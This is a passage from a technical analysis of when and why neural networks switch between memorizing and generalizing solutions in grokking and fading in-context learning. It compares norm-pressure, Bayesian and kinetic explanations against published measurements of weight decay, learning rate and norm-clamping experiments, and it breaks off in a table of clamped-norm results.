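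Adam also changes the kinetic prediction, because it divides by the typical gradient size, which is mostly noise in small batches. Doubling the batch size reduces the noise by a factor of √2, so the average movement per step grows by the same factor. The kinetic explanation then predicts a switch after about 0.7 times as many steps, instead of the same number, which is closer to the Bayesian prediction of half as many. Song found a dependence on 1/√(batch size) in the timing of small transformers. One constant in the fitted timing law followed 3.98 + 319.34/√(batch size), and it fell from 17.62 to 7.19 when full batches replaced minibatches. Other effects of noise could produce the same dependence.

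A free rate parameter can hide which measure of training time a formula uses. In the compression formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, evidence grows as γ·N^(1−α), where N is the number of steps. They acknowledge that γ absorbs training settings such as batch size. If γ were proportional to η^(1−α), evidence would grow as (ηN)^(1−α), and the formula would use the kinetic measure, ηN. If γ were instead proportional to the batch size raised to the same power, evidence would depend on the number of samples.

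Their main experiments can't distinguish these cases. Each task had one batch size and one constant learning rate, apart from a short warm-up in regression, so steps, samples and cumulative learning rate all rose together. Varying batch size and learning rate separately would distinguish them. If the switch time depends on the number of samples, then with α = 0.5, doubling the batch size should multiply γ by 1.41, and changing η should not affect γ.

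### A training set that never grows

In most grokking experiments, the network trains on the same few thousand examples repeatedly, often on all of them at every step. The posterior depends on the data and the prior, and neither changes during such a run, so the log-odds of the two solutions are the same at step 1,000 as at step 100,000. A Bayesian account can still explain which solution the network ends up with, but it needs an additional theory of why the optimizer takes so long to reach it.

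*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) describes a linear model with three weights that learns to add three numbers from a single training example, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit this example perfectly, but only (1, 1, 1) will correctly add any three numbers. The model first reaches the set of perfect fits, then moves along it to the point with the smallest norm, which is (1, 1, 1).

Suppose the weights start at (3, 0, 0), with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. The training error is already zero, and the loss gradient changes only the sum of the weights. Weight decay shrinks the differences between the weights by a thousandth per step, so the distance from (1, 1, 1) falls to 1% of its initial value after about 4,600 steps. With a Gaussian prior and nearly noise-free data, the most probable weights are already roughly (1, 1, 1) before the first step, so the whole delay comes from the optimizer.

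The delay formula gives too low an estimate in the same example. The squared norm falls from 9 towards 3 and takes about 2,300 steps to reach 3.06, but the formula gives only 540. The formula assumes that nothing opposes weight decay, but here the training example keeps the sum of the weights close to 3.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that this two-phase pattern is general when weight decay is weak. The weights first converge as if there were no decay, then drift along the set of solutions towards lower norm. The drift begins after a time of order 1/λ in gradient flow, or about 1/(ηλ) steps. A Bayesian who used this theory to explain the delay would predict the same timing as the norm-pressure explanation, so timing experiments could not tell the two explanations apart.

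### Measured delays in grokking

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the norm-pressure clock in 293 runs, mostly on modular addition trained on half the table. Their theorem has the same logarithm as the formula above, but in it the squared norm shrinks at a rate of ηλ, half the rate of pure decay. Their predicted delays for seven moduli, however, match a rate of 2ηλ. For addition modulo 97, the squared norm fell from 4,297 to 307 on average, which predicts a delay of about 1,320 steps. The measured delay was 950 steps.

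The measured dependence on λ agrees well with the formula, given that the formula has no fitted constants. The delay multiplied by λ and divided by the logarithm of the norm ratio should equal 1/(2η), or 500, for every λ. The measured values were 625, 530, 447 and 434 at λ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.

This agreement is weaker evidence for norm pressure than it looks, because the final norm in each calculation was measured after the network had grokked. While weights are simply decaying, the formula gives the time between any two moments from the norms at those moments, so it would fit the timing of any other event during the decay equally well. The agreement confirms that the weights shrank at about the expected rate. Testing whether the norm triggers the switch requires a threshold chosen beforehand. The paper does include a method for forecasting, at the moment of memorization, how long the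 delay will be, and its average error across 60 runs was 35%.

In a later paper from the same group, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong and colleagues found that freely trained networks grokked at almost the same norm across a tenfold range of learning rates (48.7 to 49.1 at weight decay λ = 3). The norm was higher with weaker weight decay, about 55 at λ = 1 and 63 at λ = 0.3. A preset threshold measured at one learning rate could therefore work at others, but not at other strengths of weight decay.

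The formula predicts the delay poorly on modular multiplication. In the norm-separation experiments modulo 97, the squared norm fell from 9,622 to 394. Weight decay alone would have done this in about 1,600 steps, but the networks took 3,320. The loss gradient was presumably holding the norm up, in which case the delay depended on both λ and how fast the network could find a lower-norm solution.

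The learning-rate results fit less well. Both the norm-pressure and the kinetic explanations predict that T doubles when η is halved. In the norm-separation experiments, T roughly doubled, from 840 to 1,760 steps, when η was cut from 0.002 to 0.001. But at η = 0.0001 it was 100,350 steps, so a 20-fold cut in the learning rate made grokking take 119 times as long. Truong and colleagues report that a straight line through T against 1/η explains 92% of the variance, and count this as confirmation, but the same line gives negative grokking times at the two highest learning rates. When they varied η and λ together, T·η·λ should have been roughly constant, but its standard deviation was about 2.7 times its mean.

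*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) reports the broadest sweep, with 384 combinations of task, network width, training fraction, η and λ. The networks had two hidden layers and learned addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97, using full-batch AdamW. Among the 297 runs that grokked, the switch time T scaled as η^−0.50 and λ^−0.64. Halving η therefore multiplied T by about 1.4, and doubling λ divided it by about 1.6.

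| Clock or measurement | Effect of η on T | Effect of λ on T |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-pressure clock | η^−1 | λ^−1 |
| Kinetic clock | η^−1 | None |
| Posterior on a fixed training set | None | None over time |
| Truong and colleagues, norm-separation runs | About η^−1.6 | About λ^−0.8 |
| Truong and colleagues, freely trained runs | About η^−0.85 at λ = 3 | Not estimated here |
| Kataria | η^−0.50 | λ^−0.64 |

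None of the clocks matches all of these results. Within the range where networks grokked reliably, stronger decay made the switch happen earlier. This is evidence against a kinetic clock that doesn't depend on λ, but not against a hybrid in which decay removes the early strategy. The exponents for η differ widely, but the norm-separation runs used learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.002, while Kataria's used 0.001 to 0.03. A relationship that is steep at low learning rates and shallow at high ones would fit both, although the networks also differed.

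The effect of the amount of data is harder to explain with the norm-pressure clock. Kataria found that doubling the training fraction made grokking about four times faster. In the contraction formula, data can affect the delay only through the starting norm and the norm at the switch. The later study by Truong and colleagues found that the norm at the switch hardly changed with the training fraction, so the effect would have to come from the starting norm, which enters the formula only through a logarithm. In a sample of Kataria's runs, the norm typically fell to 0.42 of its value at memorization, so the squared norm fell by a factor of 5.7. For the delay to be four times longer, the squared norm would have to fall by a factor of more than 1,000.

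A Bayesian can point out that more data favours the generalizing solution, but this doesn't explain the delay when the training set is fixed. Theories of training dynamics can include the amount of data directly. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes solvable models, some of them linear, in which theorists can predict the grokking time from sample size, regularization and the geometry of the problem.

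### The warm-up in the in-context regression experiments

Fading in-context learning is a better setting for testing whether the switch time counts samples, because the network usually gets new sequences at every step. Carroll and colleagues trained without weight decay, so norm pressure that depends on λ can't have set the switch time. But their runs can't show whether it counts samples or steps, because the learning rate was changing when the fades began. It rose linearly from zero to 0.003 over the first 50,000 steps.

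Performance on new tasks peaked at step 9,200 with 64 tasks and at step 14,700 with 128. The batch size was constant, so the ratio is 1.6 in both steps and samples. The cumulative learning rate, which grows with the square of the step number during warm-up, was about 2.5 at the earlier peak and 6.5 at the later one, a ratio of about 2.6. Doubling the number of tasks therefore delayed the fade by less than a factor of two when measured in samples, as in the Bayesian explanation, but by more than a factor of two when measured in cumulative learning rate, as in the kinetic one.

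These peaks mark the start of the fade, before the memorizing predictor takes over. Their timing is also noisy, jumping from step 3,300 with 46 tasks to step 9,200 with 64. Each task diversity had only one run, so estimating the exponent precisely would require repeated runs.

A shorter warm-up would help to show whether the switch time depends on the number of samples or on the total learning rate accumulated. If the learning rate reached 0.003 in 25,000 steps instead of 50,000, the network with 128 tasks would accumulate as much by about step 10,400 as it did by step 14,700 with the original warm-up. On the simplest kinetic account, its performance on new tasks should therefore peak at about step 10,400. If the switch depends on a Bayesian posterior over the samples seen, the peak should stay at step 14,700.

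The choice of clock also affects how to interpret the networks that never switched. Near the task-diversity threshold, the peak at around step 30,000 came 20% of the way through the run in steps, but only 7% in cumulative learning rate. If the kinetic clock is right, these networks had even more opportunity to switch than they would appear to have had by step count, so too little training is a less convincing reason that they didn't.

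Wurgaft and colleagues found that switch time rises faster than proportionally with task diversity, but this result has a similar problem. For that experiment, they lowered the learning rate as the inverse square root of the step number. The cumulative learning rate therefore grows only as the square root of the number of steps, so doubling it takes four times as many steps. If memorizing twice as many tasks requires twice the cumulative learning rate, the switch time would grow as the square of the number of tasks, even without a complexity penalty.

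The schedule can't account for everything, because memorization also slowed in their runs with a constant learning rate. But it could contribute to the growth, and it has the same mathematical form as the exponent α = 0.5 in their formula. Repeating the measurement at a constant learning rate would remove the ambiguity, provided the networks still switched.

### Thresholds, seeds and unfinished runs

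A switch time depends on the accuracy threshold the researcher uses to define the switch. In grokking, accuracy rises steeply, so the choice of threshold has little effect on how the switch time scales with η and λ. When Kataria raised the threshold from 85% to 99%, the exponent for η changed from −0.49 to −0.53 and the exponent for λ from −0.60 to −0.68.

The starting point of the measurement can matter more. Kataria's scaling law uses the total time from the first step, whereas the contraction formula covers only the delay after memorization. In the norm-separation experiments, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cut the total time by a factor of about 6, from 12,700 to 2,100 steps, and the delay by a factor of about 12. The delay fell more because the networks memorized more slowly under strong decay. The same runs therefore give an exponent of about −0.8 for the total time and about −1.1 for the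 delay.

Results vary with the random seed, but usually not enough to prevent comparing single runs. Kataria trained most combinations once and repeated ten of them with five seeds each, finding a typical standard deviation of 8% of the mean. The ratio between two single runs then has an uncertainty of about 11%, which is small enough to tell a doubling from no change. In the norm-separation runs at η = 0.0005, the standard deviation was 38%, so comparing a single pair of runs would be almost useless.

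Runs that end before the switch are a more serious problem, because leaving them out makes slow conditions look faster than they are. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) computes its average delays only from networks that grokked within the step budget, though it reports how many did. Suppose five networks would grok after 100,000, 200,000, 300,000, 500,000 and 900,000 steps, and the researcher stops at 400,000. The three that finish average 200,000 steps, but the average for all five is 400,000. The researcher can still tell that the median for all five is 300,000, because more than half have finished.

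This bias also flattens scaling laws. In Kataria's sweep, 59 of the 356 completed runs had not grokked by the limit of 150,000 steps, and weak decay made this more common. The main fit excludes these runs, which include some of the slowest at low λ, so the true dependence on λ is probably steeper than λ^−0.64. Kataria also fitted a survival model, which treats the step limit as a lower bound on the switch time of runs that had not grokked. Its coefficients had the same signs as those in the main fit, which supports the direction of each effect but not its size.

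An unfinished run can also look like a network that will never switch. Kataria conjectures that weight decay below about λ = 1 suppresses generalization, however long training lasts. But at some settings below that value, more than half the networks did grok, and no experiment with a step limit can show that the rest never would. The limit did allow ample time for the norm to fall. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, simple contraction would take about 8,700 steps to produce the typical fall in norm, so it does not explain why some networks were still memorizing at step 150,000.

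In the norm-separation experiments, Truong and colleagues classify λ = 0.01 and below as a regime without grokking, because no network there grokked within 15,000 steps. By the contraction formula, a typical sevenfold or so fall in the squared norm would take nearly 100,000 steps at λ = 0.01 and a million at λ = 0.001. Their theory therefore predicts that these runs would end too early to show a switch.

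Truong and colleagues had the same problem in later work, when they held the norm 30% above its usual value at the switch. They first stopped at 20,000 steps and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. But the median grokking time at the lowest learning rate was about 28,000 steps, and with a limit of 30,000 steps, at least 12 of the 16 networks grokked at every learning rate they tried.

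## Change or remove the weight penalty

If a weight penalty causes the switch, removing the penalty should prevent it. This test of the norm-pressure explanation is less direct than it looks, because the penalty strength λ also affects how fast each strategy grows and how accurately the computer calculates the loss. Gradient descent can also favour small weights without a penalty.

### Predictions for different penalties

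The table applies to a switch towards the solution with the smaller norm, as in grokking. In the Bayesian column, λ is assumed to set the width of a Gaussian prior.

| Change | Norm pressure | Bayesian | Kinetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ raised | Sooner, until the network can't fit its data | The small-norm solution gains probability | Somewhat later |
| λ lowered | Later | The small-norm solution loses probability | Somewhat sooner |
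| λ set to zero | No switch | Loss and volume alone decide | Switch still happens |
| Penalty only on the early strategy | Sooner | The later solution gains probability | Sooner, because more error remains |
| Penalty only on the late strategy | No switch | The later solution loses probability | Later or never |

In the kinetic explanation, λ matters because weight decay slows a strategy's growth. Suppose a strategy's strength is the product of two weights and grows by 0.2% per step without decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.5, each weight loses 0.05% per step, so the product grows by only 0.1%. Growing from one millionth of full strength to full strength then takes about 13,800 steps instead of 6,900. At λ = 1, decay cancels the growth entirely. The effect of decay is negligible if growth is much faster.

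All three explanations predict the same direction of effect from a penalty on one part of the network, so changing λ globally or removing the penalty completely is a more useful comparison. Removing it doesn't rule out the Bayesian explanation, because the local learning coefficient C comes from the shape of the loss and still favours some solutions when the prior is very wide.

The norm-pressure prediction may be reversed for fading in-context learning. If copying from the input takes less weight norm than memorizing, a weight penalty should preserve in-context learning.

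### Small norms without a penalty

Without a weight penalty (λ = 0), gradient descent can still find a small-norm solution, depending on where the weights start. The three-weight model described earlier generalizes only if its weights are (1, 1, 1). If they start at (3, 0, 0), they stay there, because the training error is already zero. If they start at (0, 0, 0), the gradient changes all three equally, so they move straight to (1, 1, 1), the solution with the smallest norm.

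*Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) analyzes a larger linear model in which the training data leave some directions in weight space undetermined. Weight decay shrinks the weight components along these directions, which improves the final generalization.

In classification without a weight penalty, the weights have no final size because larger scores always lower the loss, but their direction can still settle. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Lyu and Li (2020) that gradient descent keeps increasing the normalized margin of certain networks after they have fitted their training data. In these networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the scores by a fixed power of that constant. The margin is the smallest lead in score that the right answer has on any training example, and normalizing it removes the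 effect of the weights' overall size. The proof doesn't guarantee that the network reaches the largest possible normalized margin.

A larger normalized margin means a larger margin for the same norm, which is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by an efficient circuit. The total norm can therefore rise while the network moves to a more efficient solution. Suppose a two-layer network memorizes with a norm of 20 and a margin of 5, and later generalizes with a norm of 25 and a margin of 20. Scores in this network grow as the square of the norm, so the later solution could be scaled down to a norm of 12.5 and still produce a margin of 5.

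This preference can take a long time to have an effect. If a score w grows at a rate proportional to exp(−w), each additional unit takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. A very late switch at λ = 0 is therefore compatible with a preference for efficient solutions, though it shows that the switch doesn't need an explicit penalty.

### A race between copying and memorizing

Nguyen and Reddy built a model in which both learning speed and a penalty matter. In their task, each input contains 100 labeled items, followed by one of those items again, unlabeled. Each item is a random vector of 63 numbers with a label of +1 or −1 that stays the same throughout training. The network can memorize the label, or it can find the matching item in the input and copy its label. The number of item-label pairs corresponds to task diversity.

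The transformer in this experiment had one attention layer, which lets the last item draw on the others, followed by a three-layer feed-forward network. It memorized when trained on far fewer than about 10,000 pairs and learned to copy when trained on far more.

To explain this threshold, Nguyen and Reddy assume that the feed-forward part memorizes and the attention part copies. They describe the attention part with two numbers, one for how sharply it picks out the matching item and one for how strongly it passes on that item's label. Both start near zero, so copying has almost no effect on the loss at first and memorization proceeds undisturbed. Copying grows at a rate proportional to the error that memorization has left, so it never develops if the network memorizes everything first.

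In this model, copying needs a total amount of progress of about

2.5 · (context length) · exp(−initial sharpness),

where the context length is the number of labelled items in each input. The progress available is twice the memorizing part's average error probability, added up over training. With an unlimited supply of new pairs, that probability stays at one half. Copying then takes about 250 units of time for a context of 100 items and an initial sharpness of zero.

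For a finite list, Nguyen and Reddy measured the available progress by training the feed-forward part alone on 500 to 50,000 pairs. The total was always finite, so this part had enough capacity to memorize the list. It grew as the number of pairs to the power 0.7, so the threshold number of pairs should grow as the context length to the power 1/0.7, or 1.43. The measured exponent in the full transformer was 1.41. Doubling the context length therefore multiplies the threshold by about 2.7.

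This is strong evidence for a race, because the prediction came from a separate experiment on the memorizing part. A race also explains why runs with different random seeds end so differently near the threshold. A network that starts with slightly sharper attention can learn to copy before memorization removes the error, while one that falls just short never does. In about 250 runs with 9,666 pairs each, most networks either learned to copy fairly early or did not learn to within about 450,000 steps.

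Nguyen and Reddy also tested the prediction that a hint in the labels helps networks learn to copy. With randomly drawn labels, the more common label in an input is slightly more likely to be the right answer, which pushes attention towards copying. When they gave every input equal numbers of the two labels, the threshold rose greatly and many networks never learned to copy.

The standard runs used a weight decay of only 10⁻¹⁰, so these results are almost entirely about learning speed. They explain which strategy forms but not why copying later fades.

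### How the penalty makes copying fade

Once the network has learned to copy, its attention is sharp, and the important quantity is the strength w with which it passes on the label. (Here w is a single number, not the full set of weights.) With a penalty on w alone, the loss is approximately

c·exp(−w) + (λ/2)·w².

The factor c is the average of exp(−score) over the training items, where the score is the one that the memorizing part gives to the correct label. It starts near 1 and falls as memorization improves. The first term pushes w up with a force of c·exp(−w), and the penalty pulls it down with a force of λw. The two balance when

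w·exp(w) = c/λ.

The solution to this equation is w = W(c/λ), where W is the Lambert W function. The table gives w for λ = 0.00001. The third column is the probability that copying alone would give to the correct label. The last column is the approximate time w takes to adjust to a small change in c, assuming plain gradient descent with η = 0.01.

| Loss factor c | Attention strength w | Probability from copying alone | Adjustment time |
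|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.39 | 97% | 2.3 million steps |
| 0.00001 | 0.57 | 64% | 6.4 million steps |
| 0.000001 | 0.09 | 52% | 9.2 million steps |

Copying fades when c falls to about the size of λ. Accuracy on new items may fall earlier, because the memorizing part also gives those items large scores with arbitrary signs, which can outweigh the copied label.

In this model, slow learning determines when the fade happens, as long as memorization is slower than the adjustment of w. The penalty is still necessary, because with λ = 0 nothing pulls w down and it keeps growing, though ever more slowly. The kinetic and norm-pressure explanations are therefore both needed to account for the fade here.

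The penalty can also affect the timing of the fade. If c fell in inverse proportion to training time, a λ ten times smaller would delay the fade tenfold. If c fell abruptly, the adjustment time would set the delay, and that also grows as λ shrinks. Nguyen and Reddy found that copying faded sooner with a stronger penalty on the attention layer. The network never learned to copy when the penalty was too strong, and copying didn't fade within the run when it was too weak. For their simplified model, they raised the attention penalty to 0.001 so that the fade would take fewer steps.

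They also derived a relation between two test losses. While copying dominates, the loss on familiar items with no match in the input should be about minus half the logarithm of the loss on new items with a match. If the second loss is 0.001, the first should be about 3.5. Runs in which copying faded fit this relation closely. This supports the assumption that the two parts are independent, but it provides little evidence about the penalty, because λ does not appear in the relation.

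### Fading with no penalty

Carroll and colleagues used no weight decay or other explicit regularization, yet their networks with 16 to 128 tasks moved from the generalizing predictor to the memorizing one. Some fades therefore don't require a weight penalty.

The type of loss may explain the difference. Carroll and colleagues trained on squared error, which penalizes an output for being too large as well as too small. If the correct output is 2 and each of two strategies supplies 2, their sum is 4 and the squared error is 4. One strategy's contribution must therefore shrink as the other's grows. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, two strategies that agree on the label both lower the loss. The memorizing predictor in Carroll and colleagues' regression task is also slightly more accurate, so switching to it reduces the squared error.

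Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments are harder to reconcile with Nguyen and Reddy's model, because in-context learning faded without a penalty even though they used a classification loss. One important difference is the accuracy of copying, since Nguyen and Reddy's inputs repeat the item exactly, while Singh and colleagues used different drawings of the same character. Singh and colleagues also suggest that attention always spreads a little over the other items in the input, so it can't single out the match perfectly, and that this may give memorization a long-run advantage.

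A small addition to Nguyen and Reddy's model shows how this could work. Suppose copying gives the wrong label on 1% of training inputs. Before the network memorizes the labels, the loss is lowest at w = log(99), or about 4.6. Afterward, it is lowest at half that value, about 2.3, even with no weight penalty (λ = 0). The memorized scores can keep growing and dominate the output, though attention doesn't fade completely. This fits the later finding by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues that in-context learning stopped fading when both drawings were identical.

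With a moderate penalty, in-context learning in the 2023 experiments persisted until training ended, while in-weights learning appeared and then faded slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that the in-context solution has the smaller norm. The training loss, including the penalty, also levelled off at a higher value instead of continuing to fall. This suggests that the penalty changed where the network settled, but in-context learning may still have been fading much more slowly.

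Above a penalty strength (λ) of 0.0001, in-context learning faded again, but in-weights accuracy never rose above zero. The penalty was too strong for either strategy to persist, so the network did not switch from one solution to another. An experimenter who compared only λ = 0 with a very high λ could conclude that the penalty makes no difference.

Singh and colleagues also applied weight decay to separate parts of the network. In-context learning still faded when they penalized only the attention layers, but it faded less when they penalized the feed-forward layers or the part that processes the images. Since feed-forward layers are a likely place to store memorized labels, this agrees with Nguyen and Reddy's model, in which a heavier penalty on attention promotes the fade. But decay in the feed-forward layers could preserve in-context learning either by penalizing the memorized solution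 or by slowing memorization down.

Singh and colleagues studied network width using training sets that only in-context learning or only in-weights learning could solve. The same data could help separate these effects. Training on the in-weights-only data with the same selective penalty would show how much the penalty slows memorization when no other strategy competes with it. A kinetic model could then use that measured rate to predict how long in-context learning should last. The original experiments had only two seeds per condition, so estimating such delays precisely would require more runs.

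### Grokking without weight decay

Many networks fail to grok when λ = 0. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking in a one-layer transformer without weight decay, and their measurements suggested that the generalizing circuit had not formed at all. When Miller and colleagues removed the penalty from a linear classifier that grokked with it, they saw no grokking after a million epochs.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar contrast for addition modulo 31. None of five networks trained with Adam grokked within 15,000 passes at λ = 0, while all did at the tested values from 0.0001 to 0.003. At 0.01, the networks could not fit the training set. The paper also measures the norm of the part of the weights that has no immediate effect on the training outputs. After 300 passes, this norm was about 36 without decay and 31.3 at λ = 0.0001. It was lower in every run that grokked than in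 the runs without decay. But some configurations with other learning rules had norms below 31.3 and still only memorized, so no single early threshold predicted whether a network would grok.

These failures are weaker evidence for norm pressure than they seem, because some may come from rounding errors. A classifier usually turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. With 32-bit numbers, adding less than about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. Once the right answer's score leads by about 16, the terms for the wrong answers can therefore disappear from the sum. The calculated loss then becomes exactly zero, and the right answer's score no longer receives a gradient. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

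They trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With larger training sets, the networks began to generalize, then stopped when softmax collapse set in. Calculating the softmax with 64-bit numbers, which can represent a lead of about 36, delayed the stop. With 40% of the addition table as training data, collapse came before test accuracy improved at all. In a separate check, setting the right answer's gradient to zero stopped generalization in a very similar way.

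Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential with a function that grows much more slowly. For scores of 10 and −10, an exponential makes the first term about 485 million times the second, while their function makes it 121 times as large. With this change, called StableMax, the same kind of network grokked with 40% of the data and no weight decay. The network's norm rose substantially during training.

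Grokking therefore doesn't require the weight norm to fall, and a failure at λ = 0 can have a numerical cause. But StableMax changes the loss function as well as the rounding errors, so its results don't show the effect of rounding alone. Comparing 32-bit with 64-bit numbers isolates that effect better, though the runs with 40% of the data failed to grok even with 64-bit numbers.

The loss function also matters in the best-known kinetic account of grokking. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) attribute the delay in generalization to a network that first fits its data with nearly fixed internal features and only later learns better ones. They expect this delay when the initial features suit the task badly, the features change slowly at the start of training, and the dataset is large enough for the network to generalize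 eventually but too small for test loss to fall as fast as training loss. According to Chou and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues developed the theory for polynomial regression in a two-layer network trained by plain gradient descent. A parameter that scales the output controls how slowly the features change.

Squared error limits how large the outputs grow, so it avoids softmax collapse without a weight penalty. Prieto and colleagues argue that this explains why shallow networks can grok at λ = 0 with squared error. But networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in the same settings, so the choice of loss is not the whole explanation.

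Researchers have also reported grokking while the norm rises in several other experiments. According to Truong and colleagues, Golechha (2024) found it without weight decay on handwritten digits and film reviews, and concluded that the norm is correlated with grokking but does not cause it. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports it for modular addition and subtraction in student networks, which learn from the outputs of a teacher network. The norm rose throughout training with Adam and no weight decay. The teacher may already steer the student towards the generalizing solution, so this is weaker evidence about networks that learn from the data alone.

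Some networks may also escape memorization through optimizer instabilities. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes earlier work in which changes in generalization accompanied unstable training and rapid growth in the norm. Prieto and colleagues suggest that such episodes prevent complete softmax collapse, which could explain some cases of grokking without weight decay.

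### Penalties other than L2

*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* tests whether grokking specifically needs an L2 penalty, which is applied to the squared weights. It compares this with an L1 penalty on their absolute values and a nuclear-norm penalty, which favours weight matrices that combine only a few independent patterns. All three produced grokking in a feed-forward network trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. With the L1 penalty, the L2 norm rose while the network generalized.

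The paper proves that when the penalty favours a generalizing solution, the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate η times the penalty strength λ. Training first reduces the loss while the weights stay near their starting point. Once the loss gradient is small, the penalty slowly moves the weights towards a solution with the favoured property. Weight decay produces the same dependence on η and λ, so observing it does not show that the L2 norm controls the switch.

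Which penalty works depends on the problem. Suppose two weights, x and y, fit the data whenever x + 2y = 2, and the true solution is (0, 1). Minimizing the L1 penalty gives this solution, because its absolute values have the smallest possible sum, 1. Minimizing the L2 penalty gives (0.4, 0.8) instead, because the squared weights add up to 0.8 there, compared with 1 at the true solution.

The paper's larger example has 100 unknown weights, only five of them nonzero, and 30 measurements. The learning rate was 0.1 and the L1 penalty strength was 0.00001, so the inverse of their product is one million steps. The training error fell first, and the error in the recovered weights fell much later. When training started from large weights with only an L2 penalty, the test error also dropped suddenly as the norm shrank, but the network never reached the correct solution, so a sudden improvement during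 norm decay can occur without real generalization.

Depth can replace the penalty. In deeper linear networks, where several layers multiply together, gradient descent reached solutions with few nonzero weights or few independent patterns without any explicit regularization, while a shallow model needed the right penalty to reach them. Adding layers to a linear network changes which solutions gradient descent reaches, even though the network can still represent only the same functions. A result at λ = 0 in one architecture may therefore not apply to another.

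These findings count against a theory in which the total L2 norm must fall to a particular value. They support a broader version of the norm-pressure explanation, in which any suitable penalty can drive the switch. They don't distinguish that version from a Bayesian explanation, because penalties other than L2 also correspond to priors. The L1 penalty, for example, corresponds to a Laplace prior.

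### The defence of the norm

Truong and colleagues object that studies such as Golechha's record the norm without controlling it. A rising norm in one experiment doesn't show that changing the norm would have no effect. The same objection applies to many results that support a norm threshold.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* reports such a threshold. In five networks of the same width, the typical size of a weight at grokking was 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. The paper concludes that the activation function, the nonlinear step between layers, affects how fast the norm reaches the threshold but not the threshold itself. However, the norm fell quickly at first and then levelled off, and grokking happened when it was near its lowest. If networks of the same width level off at similar norms, any event late in the decline will happen at a similar norm, whatever causes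 it.

*Beyond Progress Measures* argues for the role of the weight penalty without relying on a threshold. It says that weight decay makes the network treat neighbouring inputs more uniformly, which extends the learned answers to nearby pairs in the table. If so, grokking without weight decay would need another source of uniformity, such as a preference built into gradient descent.

The examples with rising norm also don't refute circuit efficiency, because the scores may have grown even faster than the norm. Researchers could test this by comparing the norms needed to produce the same margin before and after the switch. If the generalizing solution needed more norm for the same margin in networks trained without a penalty, efficiency would not explain the switch.

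### Controls for a λ experiment

Changing the weight penalty λ from the start of training also changes the early solution, the norm at which it forms, and sometimes whether it forms at all. A cleaner method is to train one network until the early solution is stable, copy its weights and optimizer state, and continue training each copy with a different λ. Any later difference between the copies then comes from the penalty during the delay. If the switch happens at the same time in every copy, including the one with λ = 0, the explicit penalty does not control its timing.

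This test needs a wide range of λ and many seeds. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, small networks learning addition modulo 10 grokked in 20% of runs without decay, 27% at λ = 0.01, 90% at λ = 0.1 and none at λ = 1. A single run at λ = 0 could therefore suggest either that grokking needs decay or that it doesn't. Comparing only λ = 0 and λ = 1 would suggest that decay prevents grokking, even though a moderate amount strongly promotes it.

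With Adam, a weak L2 penalty can shrink the weights about as fast as a strong one once the penalty supplies almost all of the gradient, because Adam's rescaling then nearly cancels λ. AdamW avoids this problem. Runs at λ = 0 also need to be checked for softmax collapse, for example by counting the training examples whose calculated loss is exactly zero and repeating the run with 64-bit numbers.

With these controls, varying λ can show whether an explicit penalty is necessary, and whether it affects the final solution, the switch time or both. Telling these effects apart requires training long enough for the slowest case to switch. Varying λ still cannot separate norm pressure from a Bayesian account that uses the same penalty as its prior.

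Removing the penalty after the switch is a poor substitute for removing it beforehand. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, suppose copying has faded to w = 0.09 and the memorizing part has left a loss factor of c = 0.000001. Without the penalty, w would start to grow again, but at η = 0.01 it would need about 160 million steps to reach 1. Copying would appear to be permanently gone, even though the penalty was needed to remove it.

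## Hold the weight norm fixed

Changing the weight penalty λ affects more than the norm. An experimenter can instead clamp the norm, which means holding it at a chosen value, and see whether the network still switches. In small networks that learn modular arithmetic, grokking still occurs under the clamp but takes much longer when the held norm is high.

### How the clamp works

After every optimizer step, the clamp multiplies all the weights by the same number, so that the norm returns to its target R:

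w ← w·R/‖w‖.

If R is 50 and a step raises the norm to 50.1, the clamp multiplies every weight by about 0.998. This fixes the total norm, but norm can still shift from one part of the network to another. Suppose a memorizing part has a norm of 48 and a generalizing part, made of different weights, has a norm of 14. The total norm is √(48² + 14²) = 50, and it would still be 50 if the two parts swapped norms.

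Under AdamW, the clamp also cancels the effect of λ almost exactly, because it immediately undoes the uniform shrinkage from weight decay. At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, decay then changes only the relative size of the gradient update, by about 0.1%. The clamp therefore changes the norm without changing the strength of decay, which adjusting λ cannot do.

Clamping the norm still leaves some pressure on the weights. When the loss gradient would increase the norm, the clamp shrinks every weight to compensate, so weights that the gradient no longer maintains fade much as they would under weight decay. With plain gradient descent, a clamped network stops changing where the loss gradient is parallel to the weights. The same condition holds at a minimum of the penalized loss for some value of λ. In effect, the clamp replaces a fixed λ with whatever value keeps the norm constant.

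### Grokking at different held norms

Truong and colleagues applied the clamp to a two-layer network learning addition modulo 59 from 40% of the addition table. Without a clamp, the network grokked when its norm had fallen to about 54.6. After memorization, they held the norm at between 0.85 and 1.30 times this value. For each of 16 seeds, all conditions shared the same starting weights and training examples. The table gives the median number of steps to 90% test accuracy at the lowest and highest of their four learning rates.

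| Held norm, relative to usual | Norm | η = 0.001 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
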